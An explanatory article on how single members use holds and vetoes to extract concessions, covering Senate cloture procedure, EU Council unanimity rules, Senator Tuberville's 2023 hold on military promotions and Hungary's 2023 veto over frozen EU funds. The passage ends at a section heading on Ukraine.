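# Single-member holds used to extract concessions in the US Senate and EU Council

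## How one member can stop a decision in the US Senate and the EU Council

In both the United States Senate and the Council of the European Union, a single member can hold up the others. The Senate's 100 members must approve the president's nominees for many posts, and any senator can slow an approval by objecting to the quick procedure the Senate normally uses. In the Council, where ministers of the 27 member states adopt EU laws and foreign-policy decisions, one government can stop certain decisions by voting no. Members of both bodies have used this power to seek concessions, sometimes on unrelated matters. Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama held up the promotions of hundreds of US military officers in 2023 over a Pentagon policy on travel for abortion, and Hungary's government blocked EU decisions on Ukraine while the EU was withholding billions of euros from Hungary. People who write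 rules for artificial intelligence face a related choice when they decide whose approval a system needs before anyone may release it or let it act.

### Some terms, and a spare room

Five housemates have a spare room. Under their agreement, a newcomer may move in only if all five say yes. The room costs $600 a month, and while it is empty they each pay $120 of that. Four of them want to rent it to a friend, but the fifth, Sam, says no.

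Sam has *blocking power*, the ability of one participant to stop or delay a decision that the others want. The *default* is what happens if they reach no agreement. In this case, the room stays empty and everybody, including Sam, pays $120 a month. Suppose Sam has nothing against the friend but wants the parking space, and offers to say yes in exchange for it. This is *linkage*, making consent to one matter depend on a demand about another. *Leverage* is what Sam can obtain by offering to stop blocking. If Sam gets the parking space and would not have got it without the block, the space is a *concession*. If the parking rota was about to give Sam the space anyway, Sam has gained nothing by blocking, even if the neighbours think otherwise.

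The other four may also have a *way round*, a lawful way to reach their goal without Sam's consent. Suppose the landlord will bring in a lodger at the request of a majority, for a one-off fee of $400. Without that option, the four together lose $480 a month, or $5,760 a year, and might concede a lot to end the problem. With it, they have no reason to give Sam anything that costs them more than $400. Sam's leverage is therefore limited by whichever costs the four less, living with the default or using the way round. Sam also loses $120 a month, and a blocker who suffers from the default will find it harder to hold out.

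### Unanimous consent and the hold

The president can appoint officers of the United States only with the Senate's "Advice and Consent". This requirement covers about 45,000 military appointments and promotions and about 4,000 civilian posts in each two-year Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Presidential Nominations* (2025). Few of these nominees are controversial. One Air Force list from 2023, cited in a Congressional Research Service memo that year, included 391 officers nominated for the rank of major.

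The Senate approves such lists by unanimous consent, which lets it act immediately if no senator objects. The majority leader, who heads the larger party and controls the timetable, asks the Senate to confirm everyone on the list, and the presiding officer asks whether any senator objects. If none does, the Senate has confirmed them all without debate or a roll call. Senators describe a single vote on many nominees as acting en bloc. On 30 September 2023, during Tuberville's hold on generals and admirals, they confirmed 4,280 military nominees together, according to the Congressional Research Service's *S.Res. 444* (2023).

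Leaders prefer to learn of objections before going to the floor. The Congressional Research Service's *Holds on Nominations* (2023) explains that the majority leader checks with the minority leader and all other senators before requesting unanimous consent. At this stage, a senator can place a hold by notifying the party leader that he or she will object to taking up a nomination or bill quickly. A blanket hold covers a whole category, such as every nominee to one agency.

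*Proposals to Reform “Holds” in the Senate* (Oleszek, 2011) describes holds as an informal custom, and the Senate's rules and precedents do not mention them. Written holds began as routine scheduling requests in the late 1950s, when Lyndon Johnson was majority leader, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Holds” in the Senate* (2017). The majority leader still decides whether to honour a hold, and for how long. Leaders usually do, because the rules allow the senator to object, and the senator could then filibuster, prolonging debate so that the Senate cannot reach a vote. A leader who ignores a hold may lose hours or days of floor time, so it is usually easier to set the nominee aside and find out what the senator wants.

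Senators place many holds only to get notice before the Senate acts, or time to read up on a nominee. Other holds are meant to defeat the nomination or retaliate against a colleague. Scholars call the kind that invites bargaining a Mae West hold. Linking a nomination to a separate issue is also an ordinary use of the hold. The Congressional Research Service notes that senators have announced holds to win concessions from the executive branch on matters not directly related to the nominee, and it does not suggest that this breaks a rule.

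For decades the leader kept the name of a senator who placed a hold private, even from other senators. A 2007 law required senators to disclose a hold within six days of session after a leader objected on their behalf. Two senators could avoid disclosure by taking turns, since each new hold restarted the clock. In 2011 the Senate voted 92 to 4 to shorten the period to two days and start it when the senator gives the leader written notice. Senators published 24 notices in 2011–2012, nine in the next Congress and 34 in the one after. The Congressional Research Service warns against reading much into these numbers, because a senator can also place a hold by phoning the leader's office, and it is unclear whether the disclosure rule covers phone calls.

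### What an objection costs the majority

If the senator will not give way, the majority can still confirm the nominee. The tool is cloture, the Senate vote that limits debate and so forces a decision despite an objection. The steps for one nominee are these:

1. The Senate agrees, normally by a quick voice vote, to take up the nomination.
2. The majority leader files a cloture motion, which at least 16 senators must sign.
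3. The Senate waits until the second day of session after that. It can do other business in the meantime.
4. Senators vote on cloture by roll call. A simple majority is enough.
5. Debate continues for a limited time, during which the Senate can turn to other business only by unanimous consent.
6. Senators vote on the nominee, and again a simple majority is enough.

The time allowed for debate in step 5 depends on the post. Until April 2019 the limit was 30 hours. The Senate then cut it to two hours for most nominees, but kept 30 for the Supreme Court, the federal appeals courts and 21 top executive positions. The Congressional Research Service's *Consideration of Nominations En Bloc* (2025) lists these 21 positions as the heads of the 15 departments and six others, such as the US Trade Representative and the chairman of the Federal Reserve. The list includes no generals or admirals, so military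 promotions fall under the two-hour limit.

Each officer can take up to about 2 hours 31½ minutes of the Senate's time. Two roll calls take about 15 minutes each, debate takes up to two hours, and the Congressional Research Service's analysts allowed a minute and a half for the opening motions. The two-day wait hardly matters, however long the list, because the leader can file cloture motions on many nominees on the same day and the waiting periods run at the same time. But the Senate must repeat the votes and debate for each person.

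| Nominees | Floor time | In eight-hour days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 hours | less than half a day |
| 10 | 25 hours | 3 |
| 100 | 253 hours | 32 |
| 273 | 689 hours | 86 |

The last row is a real case. In September 2023, the Congressional Research Service estimated that bypassing the hold on 273 generals and admirals would take 689 hours and 20 minutes of floor time, as White reported in *700 hours of voting required to bypass Tuberville hold* (2023). Including the initial wait, the process would take 30 days and 17 hours of work around the clock, according to the memo as quoted by Mediaite. The Senate would have had to drop all other business, including the federal budget.

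That figure is a disputed estimate, though every version comes to several hundred hours. Tuberville's spokesman told White that a confirmation should take two hours, which would bring the total below 600. The claim has some merit, since two hours is a ceiling and debate ends sooner if nobody wants to speak. A senator with no allies would also struggle to fill the 2 hours 31½ minutes. The rules require a roll call on cloture, but the Senate can take the final vote by voice unless about 11 senators ask for a roll call. Without that second roll call, the total for 273 officers falls to roughly 620 hours. A senator with a group of allies could instead force roll calls on the opening motions, which would add half an hour per nominee, or 136.5 hours in all.

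A hold on one nominee is a nuisance that a majority leader who cares about the post can overcome by spending an afternoon on it. A blanket hold on hundreds of officers uses the same rule and takes the senator no more work, but it takes the leader months to overcome. Desjardins (2025), in *A Senate rules change flying under the radar*, called time the Senate's most important currency, and a blanket hold forces the majority to use more of it. The majority can still get a few people confirmed at a time by choosing the most urgent posts and leaving the rest to wait.

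Nominees normally stay in their old rank or job while they wait. Nominations still pending at the end of a session, or when the Senate breaks for more than 30 days, go back to the president, who must then submit them again. The Senate often waives this rule, but doing so requires unanimous consent.

Cloture is harder to reach on bills than on nominations. It takes three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 votes, so a senator whose hold 40 colleagues support can block a bill permanently. A lone senator can only delay a nomination.

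### Two councils and their voting rules

The EU has two bodies with nearly the same name. The European Council consists of the heads of state or government of the member states, its own president, and the president of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under Article 15 of the Treaty on European Union (2016), it sets the general political direction, does not legislate, and decides by consensus unless the treaties provide otherwise. It usually meets four times a year, at the summits that appear in the news, and only the national leaders vote, according to the European Union's *European Council* page.

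The Council of the European Union (the Council) consists of ministers. It adopts legislation, mostly together with the elected European Parliament, and formally decides matters such as sanctions. A prime minister's refusal at a summit is therefore legally distinct from a minister's vote against a measure in the Council, although both represent the same government.

The Council decides about 80 percent of its legislative work by qualified majority, according to the Council of the European Union's *How does the Council vote?* A proposal passes if at least 55 percent of the states vote for it (15 of the 27) and those states have at least 65 percent of the EU's population. One government cannot block a proposal by voting no unless others join it. If the proposal comes from neither the Commission nor the EU's foreign-policy chief, the High Representative, the required share of states rises to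 72 percent (20 of the 27). Procedural questions need only 14 states.

The EU Council must decide unanimously on matters that the member states regard as sensitive, so any one of them can block a decision by voting no. The Council of the European Union's *Unanimity* lists foreign and security policy, the admission of new members, the EU's finances, the harmonisation of indirect taxes, and parts of justice and social policy among these matters. Three decisions that require unanimity matter most for Hungary's case, and they differ in what happens if a member blocks them.

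Under Article 49 of the Treaty on European Union, the Council must unanimously accept a country's application to join the EU, after the European Parliament has consented by a majority of its members. Every member state must then ratify the accession agreement under its own constitution before the applicant can join. A government that accepted the application in the Council can therefore still block accession if its country does not ratify the agreement.

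EU sanctions on a foreign country rest on a foreign-policy decision, which Article 31 of the Treaty on European Union requires the Council to take unanimously, with a few exceptions. For instance, the Council can act by qualified majority when it implements a decision it has already taken. Even then, if a government declares that it opposes the measure for "vital and stated reasons of national policy", the Council cannot vote. If the High Representative cannot find a solution, the Council can, by qualified majority, refer the matter to the European Council, which must decide unanimously.

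*The multiannual budget.* The EU sets ceilings on its spending for at least five years at a time. Article 312 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (2016) requires the Council to adopt these ceilings unanimously, with the Parliament's consent. Under the same article, if the old ceilings expire before the states agree on new ones, the last year's ceilings continue. A veto therefore leaves the EU running but blocks any spending above the old limits, and the blocker's leverage depends on how much the other states want that spending.

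### Abstaining does not block

A government can stop a Council decision that requires unanimity only by voting against it. Under Article 238 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, abstentions do not prevent adoption, so the decision passes if 26 ministers vote yes and one abstains. Under qualified majority voting, an abstention has the same effect as a no, because the threshold counts votes in favour.

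In foreign policy, a government can also attach a formal declaration to its abstention, a practice diplomats call constructive abstention. The government need not apply the decision, but it accepts that the decision commits the EU and must refrain from action likely to obstruct it. The decision is not adopted if the governments that abstain this way make up at least a third of the member states and their countries hold at least a third of the EU's population. With 27 members, that takes at least nine governments, so one or two cannot block a decision by abstaining with a declaration.

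These rules give a government that dislikes a decision a respectable way to let it pass. They also make a veto easier to interpret, because a minister who votes no has chosen not to stand aside. Either the government cannot accept the result or it wants something in return for its consent.

### Delay in the Senate, a veto in the EU

On a nomination, then, the majority can always get around a hold by using floor time. In the EU Council, more meeting time cannot overcome a government's no vote on a matter that requires unanimity. The proposal remains blocked until that government changes its mind or the others find another legal route to the same end. Duval (2026), in *The European treaties offer untapped opportunities to overcome deadlocks*, argues that the treaties already contain several such routes in foreign policy, but whether one exists depends on the subject, and most governments have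 been reluctant to use them.

The rules also differ in who can change them. A Senate majority can reinterpret the procedure that a lone senator relies on, and has done so repeatedly. In 2013 the majority lowered the cloture threshold from three-fifths to a simple majority for all nominees except those to the Supreme Court, and in 2017 it did the same for Supreme Court nominees. The 2019 cut in debate time from 30 hours to two passed by 51 votes to 48. With 30 hours of debate for each officer, the 273 promotions of 2023 would have taken more than 8,300 hours, close to a year without a break. In September 2025 another majority created a way to confirm many executive nominees in one vote without unanimous consent. A senator who places a blanket hold therefore risks that colleagues will lose patience and take away part of that power.

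An EU government runs less risk of losing its veto. As Duval points out, removing unanimity from the treaties would require the agreement of every member state, including those that use their vetoes most. The European Council can extend qualified-majority voting to more foreign-policy questions, other than military ones, or to the multiannual budget without a treaty change, but that decision must also be unanimous.

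Neither body requires a member who blocks a decision to show that the objection concerns that decision. A senator can hold up an admiral's confirmation over a policy the admiral had no part in making. In the EU, Euronews (2026) found no formal safeguard that separates a veto in defence of sovereignty from one used as leverage on an unrelated issue, and governments present every veto as a defence of sovereignty. On 1 September 2026, Euronews reported that 11 member states, including Germany, were demanding an end to what its headline called "obstructive" vetoes. In a letter to the High Representative, Kaja Kallas, they asked for more use of constructive abstention and of the majority voting that the treaties already allow. They also asked governments to stop linking foreign-policy decisions to unrelated disputes, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes*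 (2026).

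## Senator Tuberville's hold on military promotions, 2023

In June 2022 the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, which had guaranteed a right to abortion nationwide, and several states soon banned or restricted the procedure. The change mattered to the Pentagon because service members do not choose where they live. In a letter to the Senate, the Department of Defense (2023) cited an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that 40 percent of women on active duty would have no access or severely restricted access to abortion where they were serving. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered new policies in October 2022, arguing that the department would otherwise find it harder to recruit and keep people.

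The Defense Department issued three rules on 16 February 2023. Service members could wait until 20 weeks of pregnancy before telling a commander, and could take up to 21 days away from duty for an abortion or fertility treatment without using leave. The third, which caused most of the dispute, covered travel. In *Travel for Non-Covered Reproductive Health Care Services* (2023), Jeffrey Register, the Pentagon's human resources director, authorised transport, lodging and meals for troops and dependents who could not get timely care nearby. The department would pay no more than the cost of reaching the closest suitable clinic, and patients paid for the procedure.

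The travel rule's legality depended on the scope of an older federal law, which forbids the Defense Department to pay for abortions unless the pregnancy endangers the mother's life or resulted from rape or incest. The Justice Department's lawyers concluded in October 2022 that this ban did not cover travel. Twelve Republicans on the Senate Armed Services Committee, including Tuberville, disagreed in a letter that his office published in *Tuberville Continues Challenging DoD’s Illegal New Abortion Rule* (2023). They wrote that paying for travel violated the spirit of the ban, and asked how many women had refused postings to Germany or South Korea because of abortion laws there. In September 2023, the office of Jack Reed, the committee's Democratic chairman, noted in its *Reed Statement on Blocked Military Promotions* that opponents had not filed any lawsuits.

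### The threat and the demand

Tuberville, who sat on the same committee, first used a hold on this subject in December 2022, and it seems to have worked. After the Pentagon cancelled a briefing on its plans, he announced that he would hold up nominees until his office got one. The briefing took place two days later and he lifted the hold, Inside Defense reported. Rescheduling the briefing took the department little effort, and it may have planned to do so anyway.

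Tuberville then escalated, writing that he would hold every future civilian, general and admiral nominated to the Defense Department if Austin went ahead with the abortion policy, according to Fox News' *GOP Senator to hold defense nominees over DoD’s ‘irresponsible’ abortion policy*. Austin went ahead in February, and Tuberville told Herlihy (2023), a Fox News reporter, that he would follow through. He described the policy as a "radical plan to facilitate thousands of abortions a year". That forecast was far too high. Task & Purpose reported that, according to Pentagon officials, 12 service members had used the travel money between June and December 2023, at a cost of roughly $40,000.

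On the Senate floor on 25 April, Tuberville argued in constitutional terms that the dispute was "not about abortion" and that a "tyrannical executive branch" was doing the Senate's job, according to the official transcript in the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Requests* (2023). Congress had never voted for the policy. He had also warned Austin months earlier, so in his view Austin had chosen the consequences.

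In May Tuberville named two ways to end the hold: "Either follow the law or change the law" (Congressional Record, *Unanimous Consent Request*, 2023). Austin could suspend the policy, or Congress could authorise it. Tuberville welcomed a vote on a Democratic bill to authorise it, but said Austin should drop the policy if the bill failed, so a vote alone would not have ended the hold. Such a bill was also unlikely to pass, since the House put a repeal of the policy into its version of the annual defence bill.

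Tuberville also argued that a hold was the only power a senator in the minority had. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, answered in the April debate that he could propose legislation, question officials and shape the defence bill from his seat on the committee. She called the hold extortion. But Joni Ernst of Iowa, who led Republicans' effort to reverse the policy, told the Senate that they had forced two votes in the committee and lost both.

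### From 184 officers to 451

The list grew as officers retired or finished their tours and the president nominated successors. Warren counted 184 blocked generals and admirals in late April. By 12 August the number was 301, according to a Washington Post article that the White House circulated and the American Presidency Project (2023) archived. Senator Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican, put the number at 376 on 1 November. By 27 November it had reached 451, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate approves hundreds of military promotions after Republican senator ends blockade*. The Pentagon expected the hold to affect about 650 of its 852 generals and admirals by year's end.

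Tuberville insisted that he was not stopping anyone's promotion, because the Senate could vote on the officers one at a time, and he promised to support many of them. The Congressional Research Service estimated that voting individually on 273 officers would take 689 hours. At that rate, the 451 officers awaiting confirmation in late November would have taken about 1,139 hours, or 142 eight-hour days.

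Tuberville replied on 1 November that the Senate had taken more than 90 days off that year, not counting weekends, and that each officer could be confirmed in as little as two hours. At that rate, senators who spent eight hours on nothing else on each of 90 days off could have confirmed 360 officers, slightly fewer than the 376 then waiting. At the Congressional Research Service's rate, they could have confirmed 285. His arithmetic was not absurd, but confirming officers this way would have required the other 99 senators to give up every recess that year because of his objection.

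### The September votes

For months Democrats declined to hold separate votes on even the most senior officers. The Hill reported that they feared setting a bad precedent and wanted Republican leaders to deal with Tuberville. The precedent argument was weak, since the Senate usually holds roll-call votes on the top military posts anyway. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer also hoped that refusing would force Tuberville to give way, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate confirms Army, Marines chiefs as senator’s objection blocks other military nominations* (2023).

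Tuberville then turned to the cloture motion, a tool normally used by the majority. In September he said he would force a vote on General Eric Smith, the nominee to lead the Marine Corps, according to The Hill's *Senate works around Tuberville to confirm three top military officials*. Schumer changed course and scheduled votes on three officers. On 20 September the Senate confirmed General Charles Q. Brown as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest military post, by 83 votes to 11, with Tuberville voting no. The next day it confirmed General Randy George as Army chief of staff by 96 to 1 and Smith by 96 to 0.

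Each side said it had outplayed the other. Reed credited Schumer, and pointed out that Tuberville had filed a cloture motion and voted against cloture on Brown within a few hours. *Leaders of Army, Marine Corps, Joint Chiefs Confirmed by Senate* (2023), on Military.com, described a Democratic retreat, and that account fits the order of events better. But the retreat brought Tuberville no closer to ending the travel policy, and it filled the three vacancies the public was most likely to notice.

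In early November, the majority again held separate votes to confirm the heads of the Navy and Air Force and the second-in-command of the Marines. The confirmations took three days and six votes, according to an Associated Press report in the Observer-Reporter. More than 370 officers were still waiting for confirmation.

### What the delay did to the military

In a letter of 5 May, Austin set out the damage he expected and listed 64 nominations to three- and four-star posts that were due to change hands within 120 days (Department of Defense, 2023). Four stars is the highest rank in use. The law limits how long a service chief can stay, so some of these posts would fall vacant whether or not the Senate had acted. By mid-August the Army, Navy and Marine Corps all had acting chiefs, the first time in the department's history that three services had lacked confirmed leaders.

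One blocked promotion could disrupt the plans of several people. At Redstone Arsenal, in Tuberville's state, Major General Heath Collins was waiting to take over the Missile Defense Agency. A recently promoted one-star admiral ran the agency in the meantime, in a job meant for a three-star officer, and the brigadier general who was to succeed Collins stayed in Los Angeles. Lieutenant General Daniel Karbler put off his retirement because the hold had delayed his successor. The Washington Post found that four blocked promotions at the base had changed the jobs or careers of at least six more people.

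General Eric Smith was doing the top two jobs in the Marine Corps when he had a heart attack in late October, according to Defense One's *Hundreds of promotions approved after Tuberville drops hold* (2023). Two days before the heart attack, he had spoken at a conference about the stress of the holds. Supporters of a rule change cited his illness as a harm caused by the hold, though nobody showed that the workload had caused the heart attack.

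The hold left military families unable to plan. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, the Senate Rules Committee chair, gave several examples at its *Full Committee Business Meeting* (2023) in November. An Army general was paying $10,000 a month to keep his mother in assisted living until he knew where he would be posted. A naval officer's wife had left her teaching job for an overseas move that had not happened, and could neither return to the school nor start work elsewhere. Officers also went without the pay of their new rank. The Senate passed a bill in December to give them back pay, though the House had yet to approve it.

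Tuberville denied that his hold weakened the armed forces. "My hold has no effect on readiness, none," he said in April, citing Admiral John Aquilino, who had answered "No impact" when Reed asked about it at a hearing. In November he added that every job was being done and that the outgoing chairman of the Joint Chiefs had called readiness the best in years. He also thought the military had too many generals, with one for every 1,400 troops, compared with one for every 6,000 in the Second World War.

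Tuberville was right that acting officers kept the commands running, and his critics never measured any loss of fighting ability. But Aquilino spoke when the hold was only two months old, and Austin wrote soon afterwards that the full effect "may not be immediately noticeable". The disruption to careers and households is much better documented than any effect on combat. The complaint about too many generals was irrelevant because a hold does not abolish posts, and this one kept officers such as Karbler in uniform when they wanted to leave.

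### The Republican revolt

On the night of 1 November, Sullivan, Ernst, Lindsey Graham of South Carolina and Todd Young of Indiana, all Republican veterans who opposed abortion, took binders of officers' biographies to the Senate floor. Tuberville had said of the nominees in September, "They can bring them to the floor one at a time", and the four senators proposed to do that with a quick voice vote on each. Tuberville objected to 61 officers, according to *Republican Sen. Tuberville doubles down on blocking military nominees despite GOP pleas* (Pecorin, 2023).

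On the night of the first protest, Tuberville said he was still happy to vote on the nominees one by one, evidently meaning through the slow procedure of cloture and roll calls. The Congressional Record shows that when the Republican senators protesting his hold returned on 15 November, Sullivan told the Senate that it had held only two recorded votes on brigadier generals in half a century. The second protest ran past midnight, and Mike Lee of Utah helped Tuberville object, according to The Hill's *GOP senators clash with Tuberville over military nominees late into night*.

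On 14 November, the Rules Committee approved S.Res. 444, a temporary rule that would have let the Senate confirm as a group all the officers approved by the Armed Services Committee, except the eight members of the Joint Chiefs and the 11 heads of combatant commands, which run military operations in a region or in a field such as cyber warfare. The rule would have lasted until the end of that Congress, a little over a year. The committee's nine Democrats voted for it, and the seven Republicans present voted against. To pass on the floor, it would also need at least nine Republican votes.

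Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the senior Republican on the committee, objected that under the rule a simple majority could override 40 senators as easily as one. She was thinking of 2013, when the Senate agreed across party lines to shorten debate on some nominees for a limited time, and the Democratic leader changed the rules by majority vote 11 months later anyway. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, said he would oppose the resolution "at this particular moment" because talks were under way. PBS reported that some Republicans had signalled they might change their minds if Tuberville did not relent first.

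Tuberville lifted his hold on every officer below four-star rank on 5 December, after a closed lunch with his Republican colleagues. Within hours, the Senate confirmed about 425 of them. He continued to block 11 nominees for four-star posts, including the deputy chiefs of four services and the commander of Cyber Command, saying they needed more vetting. Schumer and Reed promised to keep the Senate in session until it had confirmed everyone, and on 19 December, with the holidays approaching, the Senate approved all 11 by voice vote, according to *Tuberville Blockade Finally Concludes with Confirmation of 11 Remaining Four-Star Generals* (2023).

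"We didn't get the win that we wanted," Tuberville told reporters on 5 December. "We've still got a bad policy." He acknowledged that he had gained no political concessions but said he had no regrets, according to Axios' *Senate confirms military promotions hours after Tuberville ends blockade* (2023). Schumer told the Senate that day that Tuberville had "nothing to show for his 10 months of delay" (Congressional Record, 2023).

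### Why so large a hold won so little

The officers could not give Tuberville what he wanted, because they had not written the travel policy and could not withdraw it. A military under civilian control also cannot lobby its superiors very hard. During the first protest on the Senate floor, recorded in the Congressional Record for 1 November, Graham argued that officers must obey civilian leaders and should not be punished for those leaders' decisions. McConnell told the Rules Committee that the proper target was a civilian official responsible for the policy.

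Sullivan's group had proposed that Tuberville release the officers and instead hold up the nominee for under secretary of defense for policy. He would have avoided most of the criticism but lost most of his leverage, because the administration could have left one civilian post empty for a long time. After the December release, he kept his hold on civilian Pentagon nominees, but only one was pending and hardly anyone complained.

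The hold also hurt his own party. Republicans present themselves as the party of the armed forces, and by mid-November the Veterans of Foreign Wars, the American Legion and the Military Officers Association of America had all written to demand an end to it. The Veterans of Foreign Wars had surveyed its members, including some in Alabama, and reported that they overwhelmingly wanted politicians to keep troops out of such disputes. Tuberville did have some support among veterans, and his office cited a letter from more than 5,000 of them in *Tuberville Demands Answers from the Pentagon*. But Democrats could see that Republicans were getting the blame, and Sullivan accused the Democrats of taking "a certain delight" in the affair. They had little reason to help Republicans by giving up a policy they supported.

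Austin had another reason to refuse, which was that the other 99 senators would have learned from a concession that blocking promotions works. He had warned in May that the hold would set a "perilous precedent". Suspending the travel payments would itself have had little financial effect, because few people claimed them. Graham warned his fellow Republicans that, for example, a Republican president would probably restrict aid to foreign groups that provide abortions, and a Democratic senator could then block every promotion in protest.

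The threat of a rule change seems to have ended the hold. Tuberville had leverage because confirming each officer individually would take hundreds of hours. S.Res. 444 would have let the Senate confirm nearly all of them in a single vote, leaving him with nothing. Many of his Republican colleagues also valued the power to object and did not want Democrats to start limiting it. Tuberville gave way before the resolution reached the floor, which spared them from choosing between confirming the officers and protecting the existing rule. Military.com's account also links his retreat to the growing likelihood that some Republicans would side with Democrats.

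### The travel policy ends in 2025

The policy outlived the hold by more than a year. On 24 January 2025, shortly after returning to the presidency, Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using taxpayers' money to fund or promote elective abortion. Five days later Register, who had signed the travel rule in 2023, signed a memo that removed it. Baldor (2025) reports in *Pentagon strips travel reimbursement for troops seeking abortions, fertility treatment* that the memo showed the old text crossed out in red. The change also ended payments for travel to fertility treatment.

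Tuberville said he had taken "a lot of heat" for the hold and that "as of today, it was all worth it". The Daily Citizen's *Pentagon Ends Paid Travel Expenses and Time Off for Abortions* (2025) reported that Pete Hegseth, the new defense secretary, reposted his statement and added, "Thank you for your leadership, Coach".

That thank-you is the best evidence that the hold played any part, but it is weak evidence. According to *Travel Reimbursements for Troops to Get Abortions, Fertility Treatments Nixed by Pentagon* (2025), the Pentagon gave Trump's order as its reason. That order applied to the whole government. Hegseth had already told senators that he did not think federal money should pay for abortion travel. The Association of Defense Communities' *DOD Reverses Abortion Travel Policy* (2025) noted that the reversal was no surprise. McConnell had described this way of ending the policy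 in November 2023, when he said that a minority that thinks a president's action is unlawful should go to court and then elect a different president.

The hold may have made more Republicans aware of a policy that very few people used, and perhaps that helped to bring about its removal so early in the new term. But nobody ended the policy in exchange for the promotions, which the officers had received a year earlier, and a Republican administration would very probably have ended it even if Tuberville had never objected. By then Tuberville chaired the Armed Services subcommittee on personnel, the post Warren had held when she asked him to lift his hold on the 184 officers.

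## Hungary's veto and the release of €10.2 billion, 2022 to 2024

Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister until 2026, had more leverage than Tuberville. He could block some EU decisions outright, and the EU was withholding money his government wanted. On 13 December 2023, the European Commission cleared Hungary to claim up to €10.2 billion. The next evening, the EU's national leaders agreed to open membership talks with Ukraine while Orbán was out of the room. Later that night he vetoed €50 billion in aid for Ukraine, but he accepted it on 1 February 2024.

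The EU made three decisions, each under different rules, though people often describe them as one deal in which the EU paid €10 billion and Hungary stopped blocking Ukraine. The Commission released the money by itself, and Hungary had no vote on it. EU leaders opened accession talks with Ukraine by consensus. The €50 billion in aid for Ukraine needed unanimity because it meant changing the EU's multiannual budget.

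### Why the EU froze the money

By the end of 2022 the EU had blocked more than €30 billion intended for Hungary, under three sets of rules with separate conditions.

The first set covers cohesion funds, which pay for development in the EU's poorer regions, and some smaller funds. Governments spend the money first and can claim it back only if they meet "enabling conditions", one of which is respect for the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In December 2022 the Commission approved Hungary's programmes for 2021–2027 but found that the country's courts were not independent enough. That finding blocked almost all of the €21.9 billion in the programmes, according to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on Hungary* (2023).

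The Commission had four complaints about Hungary's courts. The head of court administration, whom parliament elects, could influence judges' careers with little supervision. The president of the Supreme Court, the Kúria, had too much discretion in appointing judges and allocating cases. The Kúria could also declare it unlawful for a lower court to refer a question to the EU's Court of Justice. Public authorities that had lost a case could challenge the final judgment before the Constitutional Court. Hungary had to correct all four problems, partly by giving more power to the National Judicial Council, a body that judges elect.

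The Commission also found that Hungary breached the Charter through its treatment of asylum seekers, its limits on academic freedom, and a "child-protection" law that restricts what minors may see about homosexuality. These findings blocked only particular parts of the programmes.

Since 2021, the second set of rules has allowed the Council to withhold funds by qualified majority if breaches of the rule of law threaten the EU's finances. On 15 December 2022 the Council suspended about €6.3 billion over Hungary's public procurement, prosecution service, conflicts of interest and weak action against corruption. Hungary could not veto the suspension, but the Commission had proposed €7.5 billion, and governments agreed on the lower figure in the same week that Hungary dropped its opposition to an €18 billion loan for Ukraine and a minimum tax on large companies. Officially, the reduction reflected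 reforms that Hungary had already made. People were therefore already arguing about whether Hungary's vetoes had won it concessions a year before the better-known case.

The third set of conditions applied to the EU's pandemic recovery fund. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2023), a human rights group, put Hungary's share at €5.8 billion, and a revised plan later added €4.6 billion for energy. Hungary could receive no regular payment until it had met 27 conditions, which the Commission called "super milestones". Twenty-one of them concerned corruption and the protection of EU money, four repeated the demands about the courts, and two concerned auditing.

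| What blocked the money | Amount | Position after 13 December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Judicial independence | Almost all of €21.9 billion | Condition met, in the Commission's view; up to €10.2 billion open to claims |
| Asylum, academic freedom, the child-protection law and some technical conditions | Part of the remaining €11.7 billion | Still blocked |
| The Council's anti-corruption measures | About €6.3 billion, also part of the €11.7 billion | Still blocked |
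| The 27 super milestones | About €10.4 billion | Still blocked, apart from an advance |

The EU also used leverage, offering Hungary money in return for new laws. But its conditions had to relate to the money, by ensuring that Hungary spent it properly and respected the Charter in doing so, whereas Orbán could attach any demand to his consent on Ukraine.

### The release on 13 December 2023

Hungary passed a judicial reform in the spring of 2023 and told the Commission in July that it met the conditions on the courts. The Commission agreed on 13 December. Didier Reynders, the EU's justice commissioner, said the reforms were in "full compliance" with the agreed requirements, according to DW's *European Commission unfreezes billions in funds for Hungary* (2023).

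The new law allowed the National Judicial Council to act as a counterweight to the head of court administration and the president of the Kúria. It also set clearer rules for assigning cases at the Kúria. The Kúria could no longer review judges' questions to the EU Court of Justice, and public authorities could no longer challenge final judgments before the Constitutional Court. Hungary made these substantive changes because its EU money was blocked.

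The decision allowed Hungary to claim up to €10.2 billion for projects it had already carried out, and the Commission would pay valid claims within 60 days. The Commission could also block the funds again if the courts lost their independence, according to a 2024 paper in the register of the Council of the EU. On the same day, the Commission left the €6.3 billion suspension in place because Hungary had adopted no new anti-corruption measures.

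On 8 December the Council had approved Hungary's revised recovery plan, which allowed the country to request a separate advance of €920 million without meeting any of the super milestones. Other countries could request advances on the same terms. Hungary would have to return the money if it had not qualified for any regular payments by the end of 2026.

Daniel Freund's *Assessment of Judicial Super milestones* (2023) recommended in October that the Commission wait to see how Hungary put the reforms into practice, at least until judges had elected the new members of the National Judicial Council. Those elections were due to finish on 10 January, four weeks after the release. Freund, a German Green, is one of the European Parliament's most persistent critics of Orbán. The leaders of Parliament's four main groups, from the centre-right to the Greens, made the same request in a joint letter,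 Euronews reported on the day of the release.

That modest request had a practical basis, since the reform relied on the council to restrain two powerful officials and nobody could yet know whether its new members would be willing or able to do it. *Transparency International EU deplores EU Commission decision to unfreeze EU funds* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2023) went further and opposed any release to a government that the anti-corruption group believed had not shown it took reform seriously.

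The decision looked much worse because it came the day before the summit that would decide on Ukraine. Orbán's government had already indicated that it would tie its decisions on Ukraine to the full €30 billion, according to Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023).

### Two decisions on Ukraine in one night

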